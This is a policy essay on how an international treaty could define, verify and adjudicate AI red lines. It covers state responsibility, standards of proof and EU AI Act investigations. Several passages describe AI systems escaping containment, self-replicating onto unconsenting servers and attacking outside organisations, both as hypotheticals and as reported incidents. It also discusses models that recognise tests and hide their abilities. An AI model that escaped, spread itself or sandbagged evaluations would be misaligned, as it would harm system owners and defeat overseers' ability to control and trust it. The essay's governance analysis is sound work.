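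Secret tests prevent a developer from training a system specifically to pass them. Volkswagen knew how regulators tested diesel cars, and fitted about 11 million of them with software that could detect a test and reduce emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. But developers can't check in advance whether they comply with a test they have never seen, and have to trust whoever wrote it. A treaty body could publish the type of task, the budget and some examples, and keep only the particular network or questions secret. It could also test human approvers by secretly including requests they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

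The easiest remedy is a rule that already applies to treaties. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires good-faith interpretation, following the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. This would help an adjudicator reject a claim that a ten-second glance counts as "approval". It wouldn't allow the adjudicator to read a figure of 600 gigabytes as 400, and the International Court of Justice has held that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist".

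Adjudicators can also review a state's claim to an exemption. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel rejected Russia's argument that only Russia could judge its use of the security exception. The panel checked whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were a plausible response to it, and accepted Russia's defence. The United States maintains that no panel may review such claims, so it would probably resist a clause allowing review of AI exemptions.

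### Does a catch-all clause bring the vagueness back?

One objection to an anti-avoidance clause is that it brings back vague words like "unduly" and "substantially", when drafters chose a number to avoid arguments over such words. A developer just below the limit no longer knows whether it is complying, and a hostile government can call any efficient new method evasion, including distillation, which developers use mostly to save money.

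Specific counting rules prevent much of this. A treaty can add together work by companies under common control, and count the compute used to train a model's ancestors as part of the model's own. Neither rule requires an inquiry into anyone's motives. The rule on ancestors would have to cover only older models whose outputs a developer deliberately collected for training, because the web now contains so much AI-written text that nearly every new model learns something from older ones.

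For whatever the counting rules miss, the vague clause can have milder consequences than the precise one:

1. An activity below a limit counts as crossing it if the result is about as dangerous as what the limit prohibits, and if staying below the limit was one of the activity's main purposes.
2. Such a finding takes effect only from the day the adjudicator makes it. It can require the developer to stop or add safeguards, but not to pay a penalty for earlier conduct.
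3. A developer may describe a plan in advance and ask for a ruling, and may proceed if none arrives within 30 days.

Under this clause, a regulator could have stopped sales of the A800 within weeks but could not have fined Nvidia for the chips it had already sold. A developer would risk only the money it had put into the design, which is often enough to discourage a product whose only advantage is that it falls below the line. Paragraph 2 is weak because stopping later sales doesn't bring back those chips, and open weights are even harder to recover. For anything irreversible, the treaty should make the advance ruling compulsory, even though this would also delay harmless releases.

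The clause also depends on both sides accepting the adjudicator. In the INF dispute, Russia answered the American accusation with its own, including that US missile defence launchers in Romania could fire prohibited cruise missiles. A ban on anything "substantially similar" to a medium-range missile would have given both governments more to accuse each other of, and there would still have been nobody to settle the dispute.

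## What states would owe: an outcome or a serious effort

In the INF dispute, the missiles belonged to the governments that had signed the treaty. Companies own most of the strongest AI models, so an AI treaty has to specify what a state owes when a company on its territory crosses a red line. International lawyers distinguish two kinds of promise. Under an obligation of result, a state promises that something will or won't happen. Under an obligation of conduct, it promises to do what it reasonably can, a standard known as due diligence.

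Suppose a model escapes from a private laboratory in Lyon and installs itself on strangers' servers. If France promised that this would not happen, it is in breach as soon as the first unauthorised copy starts working, even if its inspectors visited the laboratory every week. An accuser only has to prove that the copying happened and that France's promise covers it. If France promised only to make a serious effort to prevent it, the accuser also has to prove what French officials knew, what they could have done and what they failed to do, whatever standard of proof the treaty sets. The weekly inspections would then be a good defence.

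### Three rulings on serious effort

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Bosnia's case against Serbia was the first in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it. The court called this duty "one of conduct and not one of result" and said it requires states to use "all means reasonably available to them".

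How much a state must do depends partly on its influence over the people involved. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs, and the court found that its leaders did nothing although they must have known of the danger. Serbia could not have escaped responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might succeed where one would not. By the same reasoning, a government that hosts a leading AI developer owes more than one whose citizens only use the models. The host government also could not excuse inaction by arguing that a foreign rival would have released a similar model anyway.

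The duty starts when a state learns of a serious risk, or should have learned of it. But the court held that a state breaches the duty only if the genocide then takes place. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could spend years ignoring a laboratory with no security and breach its duty only if a model escaped.

The ruling also left the content of the duty vague. Judge Skotnikov called the court's version of the duty "hardly measurable at all in legal terms" (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). He would have limited the duty to territory that a state controls, but made it an obligation of result there. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, notes that courts usually work out what such duties require case by case, but here the judges held only that manifest failures count as breaches.

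Seabed mining is a closer parallel to AI development, because private firms do the risky work. A firm that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that a sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" to secure the firm's good behaviour, but doesn't have to guarantee it. The effort required increases with the danger and with scientific knowledge, so measures that were once adequate can become too weak. A sponsor also fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of danger because the science is unsettled. By that standard, a government could hardly ignore the risk of AI self-replication after Palisade's chain of copies across four countries.

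The ICJ went further in its climate advisory opinion of July 2025. It called the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate "stringent". States must have laws that cover private companies, enforce them vigilantly, assess risks and, where necessary, consult other states. The court also held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if it causes no harm. An AI treaty that obliges states to regulate, as well as to prevent escapes, could therefore put a negligent government in breach before an AI system escaped.

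Supporters of red lines can't assume that the stringent standard applies to AI. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and the judges relied on a climate risk they considered "indisputably established". The evidence that AI can break into networks is strong, but the evidence on loss of control is more disputed, and governments would exploit the difference. Writing the standard into the treaty would be safer.

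### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for its own conduct, but usually not for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as ministries and armed forces. If an army laboratory releases a self-replicating model, the state has released it. A state answers for its soldiers even when they disobey orders, but an AI system isn't a soldier, so a treaty should specify that states also answer for any AI system their organs operate, even one that ignores its instructions.

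Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that these are three separate tests, so meeting one is enough. An intelligence agency that told a company to send a self-spreading model into a rival's networks would meet the instructions test. Control is much harder to show. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the ICJ did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because Nicaragua hadn't proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A government that gives an AI company subsidies and cheap electricity is even further from effective control. Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* criticises the effective control test for letting states avoid direct responsibility by keeping their distance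 from their proxies.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the ICJ treated it as Iran's own act from then on. A government might adopt a break-in by a company's model if it kept the stolen files and insisted that the model continue, but praising the break-in would not be enough.

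None of these articles covers ordinary commercial developers, so an escape from a company's laboratory is not normally an act of its home state. But the climate opinion makes clear that the state's failure to regulate the company can be an act of the state.

States can also agree to obligations that go beyond making a serious effort. Under the space treaties, they bear responsibility for private space activities, and the state that launches an object must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. Governments can accept such terms because a rocket launch is easy to detect. The same is roughly true of the largest training runs, but not of somebody retraining a model at home.

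### One model, three states

Suppose a company in state A publishes a model's weights. A programmer in state B spends $200 to remove the model's refusals, gives it hacking tools and runs it. The model breaks into 300 computers in state C and installs working copies of itself. The computers' owners never agreed to this, so it is unauthorised self-replication.

| State | If it promised the result | If it promised a serious effort |
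|---|---|---|
| A, where the company released the model | In breach if the promise covers every model developed there, wherever it runs | In breach if it let the company publish without testing what cheap retraining could do |
| B, where the programmer modified it | In breach if the promise covers copying that starts there | In breach if it had no law against such attacks, or ignored a warning |
| C, where the copies run | In breach if the promise covers copies on its territory | In breach if it knew about the copies and let them spread |

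The wording of an obligation of result determines which state is to blame. A promise that no unauthorised copying will occur "on a party's territory" puts the victim, state C, in breach. If the promise covers copying that starts on a party's territory, state B is responsible for a programmer it may have had no way of noticing. If it covers models developed there, state A is responsible indefinitely for files it can't recall. A could then protect itself only by forbidding open release, and negotiators who want such a ban should say so openly.

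An obligation of conduct leads to fairer answers but requires three investigations. State A has a good defence if it made the company try retraining the model on a realistic budget before release and the model stayed below the threshold. State B can't monitor every rented processor, but if State C tells it on Monday which server is sending the copies and the server is still running on Friday, B's failure is easy to prove.

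If both A and B failed in their duties, the climate opinion suggests that C could pursue either or both. To get compensation, C would need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between each state's failure and the damage. State A would reply that the programmer's retraining broke the link. C would not need to prove such a link to establish that A had breached a duty to regulate.

If A tested properly, B acted within an hour and C cleaned up quickly, no state is in breach, but 300 owners have still suffered a break-in and the programmer probably can't pay. ITLOS accepted a similar gap for seabed mining, where nobody covers the remaining damage if the sponsoring state was diligent and the firm runs out of money. It noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution instead impose liability without fault, up to a cap. An AI treaty could do the same, so that the owners receive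 compensation even though no state was in breach.

### Which promise suits which line

An obligation of result suits whatever a state controls itself. A government designs its own nuclear launch procedure and chooses everyone who works on it, so if it breaks a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision, there is little reason to ask how hard it tried. The same applies to models run by its armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the Genocide case, the ICJ inferred from states' duty to prevent genocide that they may not commit it themselves, because the opposite would be paradoxical. Judges Owada and Skotnikov rejected that inference, according to the court's summary, so an AI treaty should state both the duty not to cross a red line and the duty to prevent others from crossing it.

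An obligation of result covering private laboratories would give governments a strong reason to supervise companies, and the adjudicator would not have to decide whether a government's efforts were reasonable. But a government that can be in breach despite doing everything possible also has a reason to hide incidents, and few would sign on those terms. The weakness of an obligation of conduct is that a state can fail to prevent a disaster without breaching it. However, the ICJ observed in its climate opinion that neither kind of obligation is automatically more onerous and that the two often coexist.

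### Effort that outsiders can check

The Paris Agreement on climate change combines both kinds of obligation. Countries don't promise to meet their emissions targets, but each must submit a new plan every five years. The ICJ classed this as an obligation of result, so failing to submit a plan is a breach. The plan's content also counts, so submitting an empty one isn't enough. States that sponsor seabed mining similarly have direct duties, such as helping the International Seabed Authority and letting people seek compensation for pollution in their courts.

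An AI treaty could divide its duties in the same way:

1. A party's organs, and anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, must not cross a red line.
2. Each party must by law require a licence to train or release a model above the thresholds in an annex, and must send the treaty body the test results behind each licence.
3. Each party must report a crossing or an attempt to the treaty body and any affected state within three days of learning of it.
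4. A party that learns that a system on its territory is crossing a red line must order it to stop within 24 hours.
5. Each party must make every other reasonable effort to prevent crossings, and the effort must increase with the danger.

Paragraph 1 is an obligation of result about the state's own conduct. An adjudicator could mostly apply paragraphs 2 to 4 by comparing documents and dates, without waiting for a disaster. In the three-state case, A would be in breach of them if it had no licensing law, and B would be if it did nothing for four days. Paragraph 4 requires a state to issue an order but doesn't require the order to succeed, because a government controls its own orders but can't ensure that every copy disappears.

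A state could meet these duties only on paper. Its regulator could have two employees, license everything, and submit test results without reading them. IDAIS proposes an international audit of national rules, with access to global markets for countries that pass. Aviation has a precedent for tying market access to the quality of a country's regulator. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating because Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards. The downgrade barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until September 2023, which gave them a reason to want a competent regulator.

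Poorer states will ask for lighter duties. The climate opinion supports them in part, because due diligence depends on what a state can do. But the seabed judges warned against sponsors "of convenience", countries where companies register to escape stricter rules. Paragraph 2 should therefore apply equally to all states. A country that can't afford to evaluate a large model can still refuse to license it, or rely on another country's tests.

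### Proof before release

A stricter proposal would require developers to prove, before release, that their systems will not cross the red line. IDAIS would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The state's duty would then be easier to judge, because the state would be in breach if it licensed a model without adequate proof, whatever the model later did.

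*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares this with nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a reactor. It says developers probably cannot do the same for many current language models. Nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough, and a better analysis would probably show that the models do cross the lines. Testing can't solve this, because even millions of trials without a breach cover only requests like the ones tested, while attackers search for the rare request that causes one.

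Critics can fairly object that a standard no current product meets is effectively a ban. The post accepts that developers may have to start again with a different design, and argues that people shouldn't have to face a risk of extinction because developers don't understand their own technology. That position is reasonable for the gravest dangers, but governments should then debate the standard as a ban.

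Nuclear experience is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests. The American regulator's goal is no more than one badly damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world had five core melts in roughly its first 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in 3,000, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. The American regulator did not oversee most of those reactors, but the record is still a reason to be cautious about calculated probabilities.

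Proving something about a model's surroundings is more realistic than proving how it will behave. A developer can show that a computer has no network connection far more easily than it can show that the model on it would never try to send out its weights. This kind of proof could work for dangerous experiments inside a laboratory, but not for open-weight models. For those, and for products sold to the public, a treaty would have to set an acceptable failure rate and a standard of evidence. A regulator should also test the developer's evidence itself, since the climate opinion requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk.

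## Who decides, and on how much evidence

A government accused of neglecting its AI laboratories will normally deny it, so someone else has to decide what happened and whether it breached the treaty. In other fields, states have given such decisions to inspectors and political boards, expert teams, judges or the UN Security Council, or have kept them for themselves.

### Five ways of ruling on a breach

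At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report what they find and a board of 35 governments decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a site that Iran had not declared, and spent years asking for a credible explanation. On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3 that Iran's failure to cooperate fully had breached its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote.

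The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Proving that a state failed to answer questions is much easier than proving that it has a secret weapons programme. An AI treaty would gain the same advantage by requiring that logs be kept and inspectors admitted.

Separating the inspectors from the board keeps scientists out of the political decision and gives the result governments' backing. But governments consider their alliances as well as the evidence when they vote, and a finding doesn't make a state comply. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors ended up seeing less than before.

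The Security Council can impose duties on every state, and it can act fast when its five permanent members agree. In September 2013, five weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, it required Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2015 the council set up a team to identify who was responsible for later attacks. In October 2017 the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate three times in less than a month, and the team closed. The United States and China also have vetoes, so the council could hardly rule against either of the leading AI powers.

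Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the Russian veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, name attackers itself. In January 2023, its Investigation and Identification Team reported on the April 2018 chlorine attack that killed 43 people in the town of Douma. Syria refused to let the team in. The investigators relied on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, satellite images and calculations of how the gas cylinders had fallen. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

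An expert team can publish its reasoning for others to check, and it can work without the accused state's help. However, the Douma report took almost five years, and the team cannot punish anyone. After an earlier report by the team, the convention's members gave Syria a mild penalty for using sarin, suspending its voting rights in 2021.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears both sides, gives reasons and issues binding judgments, but only when both states have accepted its authority. Of the Security Council's permanent members, only Britain still accepts the court's general jurisdiction. An AI treaty could require every party to accept it for disputes under the treaty. The judges would still depend largely on the evidence the two sides gave them. In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia supplied important defence records with passages blacked out, and the court declined to demand the full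 versions. The judgment came almost 14 years after Bosnia filed the case. Even if a dispute over an AI model took a quarter as long, the model would probably be obsolete before the court ruled.

The remaining option is for each state to judge for itself, as the United States and Russia did over the 9M729 missile. The United States also did this on 20 August 1998, when its cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. US officials said a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of it. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, and the next year, after the owner sued, it released his frozen assets. A state that judges for itself can act within days and use intelligence it would never show to a court, but it decides its own case on evidence that nobody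 else can examine.

### How convincing the evidence must be

The OPCW's team uses the standard of "reasonable grounds", which roughly means that a careful person could conclude from reliable evidence that the event occurred, even if other explanations remain possible. The balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases in English-speaking countries, requires that a claim be more likely true than false. For the gravest charges against a state, the ICJ requires evidence that is "fully conclusive".

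The ICJ's strictest standard of proof goes back to its first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. In 1949 the judges held that a charge of such "exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than Britain had provided. But they held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships, because nobody could have laid a minefield so close to Albania's lookout posts without Albania knowing. Since Albania controlled the area and the evidence in it, the judges let Britain rely on indirect evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

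In 2007 the court applied the "fully conclusive" standard to the charge that Serbia had committed genocide. For the lesser charge of failing to prevent it, the court required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

Other institutions match the standard to the consequence instead. At the International Criminal Court, judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A simple calculation supports this approach. Let p be the probability that a breach occurred, M the cost of ignoring a real breach and F the cost of acting against an innocent party. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

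p > F/(F + M).

Suppose ignoring a real breach costs $500 million. If inspecting an innocent laboratory costs $5 million, an inspection is worthwhile once the probability of a breach exceeds about 1 percent. If sanctioning an innocent country costs $2 billion, sanctions are worthwhile only once that probability exceeds 80 percent.

By the same formula, if ignoring a breach could cost $50 trillion, sanctions would be justified at a probability of 0.004 percent, a threshold almost any country would meet. But this assumes that sanctions would prevent the catastrophe. A penalty after the fact often prevents nothing, while switching off a dangerous system might prevent the harm. The better response to a small chance of enormous harm is therefore a quick, temporary shutdown order, with the standard for punishment kept high.

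The ICJ already issues such orders. Before deciding a case, it can order a state to protect rights that are plausible but not yet established, if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. In January 2020, ten weeks after Gambia filed a genocide case against Myanmar, the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya minority and preserve evidence.

An AI treaty could set its standards as follows.

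| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | None | Inspectors |
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds | Inspectors, unless three-quarters of a political board objects |
| Suspending a system for up to 60 days | Reasonable grounds, and a risk of irreparable harm | Three judges, within 72 hours |
| Declaring a breach and ordering repairs | Balance of probabilities | A panel of judges and technical experts |
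| Sanctions | Fully conclusive evidence of a serious breach | The same panel confirms the proof, and the parties choose the sanctions |

A low standard of evidence for inspections invites abuse. An inspection of a leading AI laboratory could expose model weights or research worth billions, and a rival government might request one every month. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by letting three-quarters of its executive council stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of the request. The treaty could also make a state pay for inspections it requested in bad faith.

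A preliminary finding can also do lasting damage, because investors and foreign governments may treat "reasonable grounds" as a verdict. Inspectors could keep the request confidential until they have reported, but that would be hard if a well-known model suddenly went offline.

A single strict standard would stop inspectors from collecting the evidence they need to meet it, though its supporters argue that it would be simpler and would better protect the accused. The hardest case for graduated standards is a serious breach that is probable but not certain, say 75 percent likely. Under the standards in the table, the panel could declare the breach and order repairs but not allow sanctions, so a state that refused the repairs would escape punishment for the original breach. The treaty should therefore make disobeying a repair order a separate breach, which is much easier to prove.

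### What one positive test is worth

Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 AI systems, and 1 percent of them have crossed a red line. Their test catches 95 percent of the systems that have crossed and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that haven't.

| | Crossed the line | Did not cross | Chance that a flagged system really crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 100 | 9,900 | Not applicable |
| Flagged once | 95 | 495 | 95/590, or 16 percent |
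| Flagged by two independent tests | 90.25 | 24.75 | 90.25/115, or 78 percent |

Even when a test is 95 percent accurate, a system that tests positive once is probably compliant, because compliant systems are so common that false alarms outnumber real detections by five to one. One positive result would justify an inspection, but it would not establish a breach on the balance of probabilities. Two independent positives would meet that standard but would not be conclusive. A third would raise the probability of a breach to about 99 percent.

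The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If an engineer at the company has given inspectors a credible account of a breach, the probability before any test might be 20 percent instead of 1 percent. A single positive result would then raise it to 83 percent, higher than after two positives in random screening. But an adjudicator should raise the starting probability only on evidence about the case, such as logs or testimony. A country's reputation should not count, because its rivals would overestimate the probability of a breach.

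Repeated AI tests are often far from independent. Rerunning a test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the test. If a setup error gives a model a password it shouldn't have, the model can break in on every run. Two institutes can make the same error if they share a scaffold, use the same public test questions, or rely on the same language model to grade the answers.

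Suppose half of all false alarms recur when somebody repeats the test. The second test then leaves about 248 innocent systems flagged instead of 25, and the chance that a system flagged twice crossed the line falls from 78 percent to 27 percent. If every result recurred, right or wrong, the second test would add nothing and the chance would stay at 16 percent.

Clean results can be just as misleading. A model that recognises tests and hides its ability could pass two tests by doing this, and the second pass would give inspectors no new evidence about what it can do.

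A treaty body could measure how often errors recur by having two institutes test the same 2,000 systems, all known not to breach the red line, for example because they are far too weak to do what it prohibits. If each institute wrongly fails 5 percent of the systems and their errors are independent, about five systems should fail both tests. If 50 do, half of each institute's false alarms recur at the other. This would be only a rough guide, because weak models may not behave like strong ones.

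The best second test uses a different kind of evidence. If the first test showed that a model can copy itself onto another computer, investigators could check network records for a transfer of its weights, or ask the owner of the receiving server to search for a copy. A faulty scaffold could make the first test's result wrong, but it would not put a copy on someone else's server. Finding a copy would also show that the model had copied itself, not only that it can.

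### Who could do this for AI

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members. According to Xinhua, António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives every country the same evidence to work from. The panel summarises research. It has no inspectors, and its mandate does not cover military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members. The panel could help to agree on test methods and estimate error rates. If it were asked to accuse particular governments, it would probably lose the broad acceptance that makes its summaries useful.

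Government testing institutes have more practical skill. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among the members of their international network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But each institute belongs to a government that could be the accused, the accuser or an ally of either. A treaty could provide for testers from countries outside the dispute, but few countries have institutes able to test the strongest models. China would also have little reason to accept findings from a network it doesn't belong to.

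Private companies could do the testing instead. The Future Society describes a proposal from the Athens Roundtable under which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Supporters point to UL Solutions, which tests and certifies product safety. Private verifiers could add capacity quickly, but a verifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. In September 2018 the Brazilian arm of the German certifier TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam near Brumadinho stable. The dam collapsed four months later, killing 270 people. A treaty body could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. Even then, verifiers should supply evidence and leave the ruling on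 a breach to somebody else.

Some campaigners want a new agency. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a treaty proposal based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would create an agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor AI chips and carry out challenge inspections. Scher argues that inspectors could find large data centres by their electricity use, since one Nvidia H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home. Scher is less sure about small data centres, and calls verifying a ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points.

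Chip monitoring provides good evidence of a secret training run but little evidence of whether a model deceived its overseers. A new agency would need investigators with access to logs and weights as well as buildings. It would also take time to create. The OPCW began work in 1997, four years after states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Until an agency existed, the most practical arrangement would probably be for the UN panel to review the methods, the institutes to run the tests and an arbitration panel named in the treaty to rule on alleged breaches.

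### The European investigations

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies, is the nearest thing to a working adjudicator for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require corrective measures. As Christoph explains, it can have independent experts evaluate a model, ask for the source code, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

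A group of 60 outside experts advises the Commission's AI Office. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than three may come from any one country, according to the European Commission. If the group alerts the office to a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model concerned.

Two incidents that summer were the first test of these powers. Tech Policy Press reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped and broken into Hugging Face days before the powers took effect. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who leads its work on AI, complained in The Next Web that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI escape "from a corporate blog".

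On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests about the incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The expert group contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

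Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This was still the case on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

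### Does the research exemption apply?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents because both happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models and systems before they go on the market or into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research.

Article 2(6) is little help to the companies. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads "sole" to mean that the model or system can have no other purpose. Article 2(6) would then not cover a model its developer also plans to sell. Pistillo also compares the Act with EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, an experiment that reaches other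 companies' servers is no longer in controlled conditions. Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how far the comparison applies to AI.

Article 2(8) is a much stronger defence, and the Commission has three possible replies.

The models may already have been in service when they were tested. Pistillo argues that using a system inside the company that built it can count as putting it into service. On that reading, if staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were already using a model for everyday work, any later test came after it was put into service. The companies know whether this happened, but outsiders mostly don't.

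Another reply is that the agent's activity on Hugging Face's servers counts as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. This stretches the Act's definition, because the Act describes such testing as something people do to gather data about a system, and nobody planned to test the agent on Hugging Face.

The most convincing reply relies on the duty to assess and reduce severe risks, which the EU's code of practice applies to a model's whole life, including its development before release. If a company later put the model on the market, the Commission could ask how carefully it had managed the risks beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the escape would be evidence of a breach but not the breach itself, and the Commission would have to prove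 the company's precautions were inadequate. The argument is weaker for a model the company never released.

The Commission may also face a timing problem, because the duties on developers applied from August 2025 but its power to impose fines began only in August 2026. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid that dispute by examining what OpenAI did after 2 August, such as whether it fixed the fault and answered questions truthfully.

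Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may turn out to be right, but a reader of the Act couldn't have known that in advance. A narrow reading of the exemptions would also have drawbacks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act already fails to account for how AI researchers work. A university also has fewer lawyers than OpenAI to help it comply.

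A treaty could avoid the problem by exempting a test only while its effects stay on computers whose owners have agreed to take part. A laboratory could then provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed network without crossing a red line, but the exemption would end as soon as the model reached an outsider's server.

The Commission may never have to decide the legal question. It can make a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. That could make laboratories safer within months, whereas contested fines can take far longer. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that most of the decision was void. But a settlement would leave the next company as uncertain about the exemption as before.

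The Commission also investigates, decides and sets the fine, subject to review by the EU's courts. Its capacity is limited. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has also struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A treaty agency would have the same problems, and would need governments' cooperation even to reach the companies.

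### Demands for proof and false accusations

Several participants in the Athens Roundtable warned that industry demands for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could leave some systemic harms permanently unaddressed. They were discussing psychological manipulation, which affects people differently and often causes harm only after a delay. Researchers can count how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, but it is much harder to prove that a particular conversation caused an injury. A company that insists on that proof before acting can keep selling the product for years.

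The opposite danger is that governments act on weak evidence. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have been an example, but its effects lasted only weeks. A state falsely accused of hiding a dangerous AI project could face sanctions for years, or an attack like the one on al-Shifa. It might have to show rivals its military systems to prove its innocence.

An adjudicator shouldn't demand a probability where nobody can calculate a reliable one. It can accept documents, testimony and expert judgement, as courts do, if it explains in writing why the innocent explanations are less convincing. It should also be able to draw conclusions from missing evidence, because a demand for conclusive proof would otherwise reward companies for destroying records. If a company deletes logs that the treaty required it to keep, the adjudicator could presume that they would have supported the accusation,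 unless the company shows that the loss was accidental.

An accused state or company should have a comparable right to ask the panel to examine the accusation and, if the evidence doesn't support it, publish that finding. Sudan asked for an outside investigation of al-Shifa in 1998 and never got one.

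## Writing the lines in advance or developing them case by case

The argument over the AI Act's research exemption arose partly because legislators wrote the exemption before any AI agent had left a test and broken into another company's servers. Treaty drafters will also fail to foresee some cases. They can try to settle as many cases as possible in the text, or write a general rule and let an adjudicator interpret it case by case.

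### No vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against taking vehicles into a park to show why no text can settle every case. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. General words have clear central cases and other cases that share only some of their features. Hart called this "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Definitions reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they also use general words.

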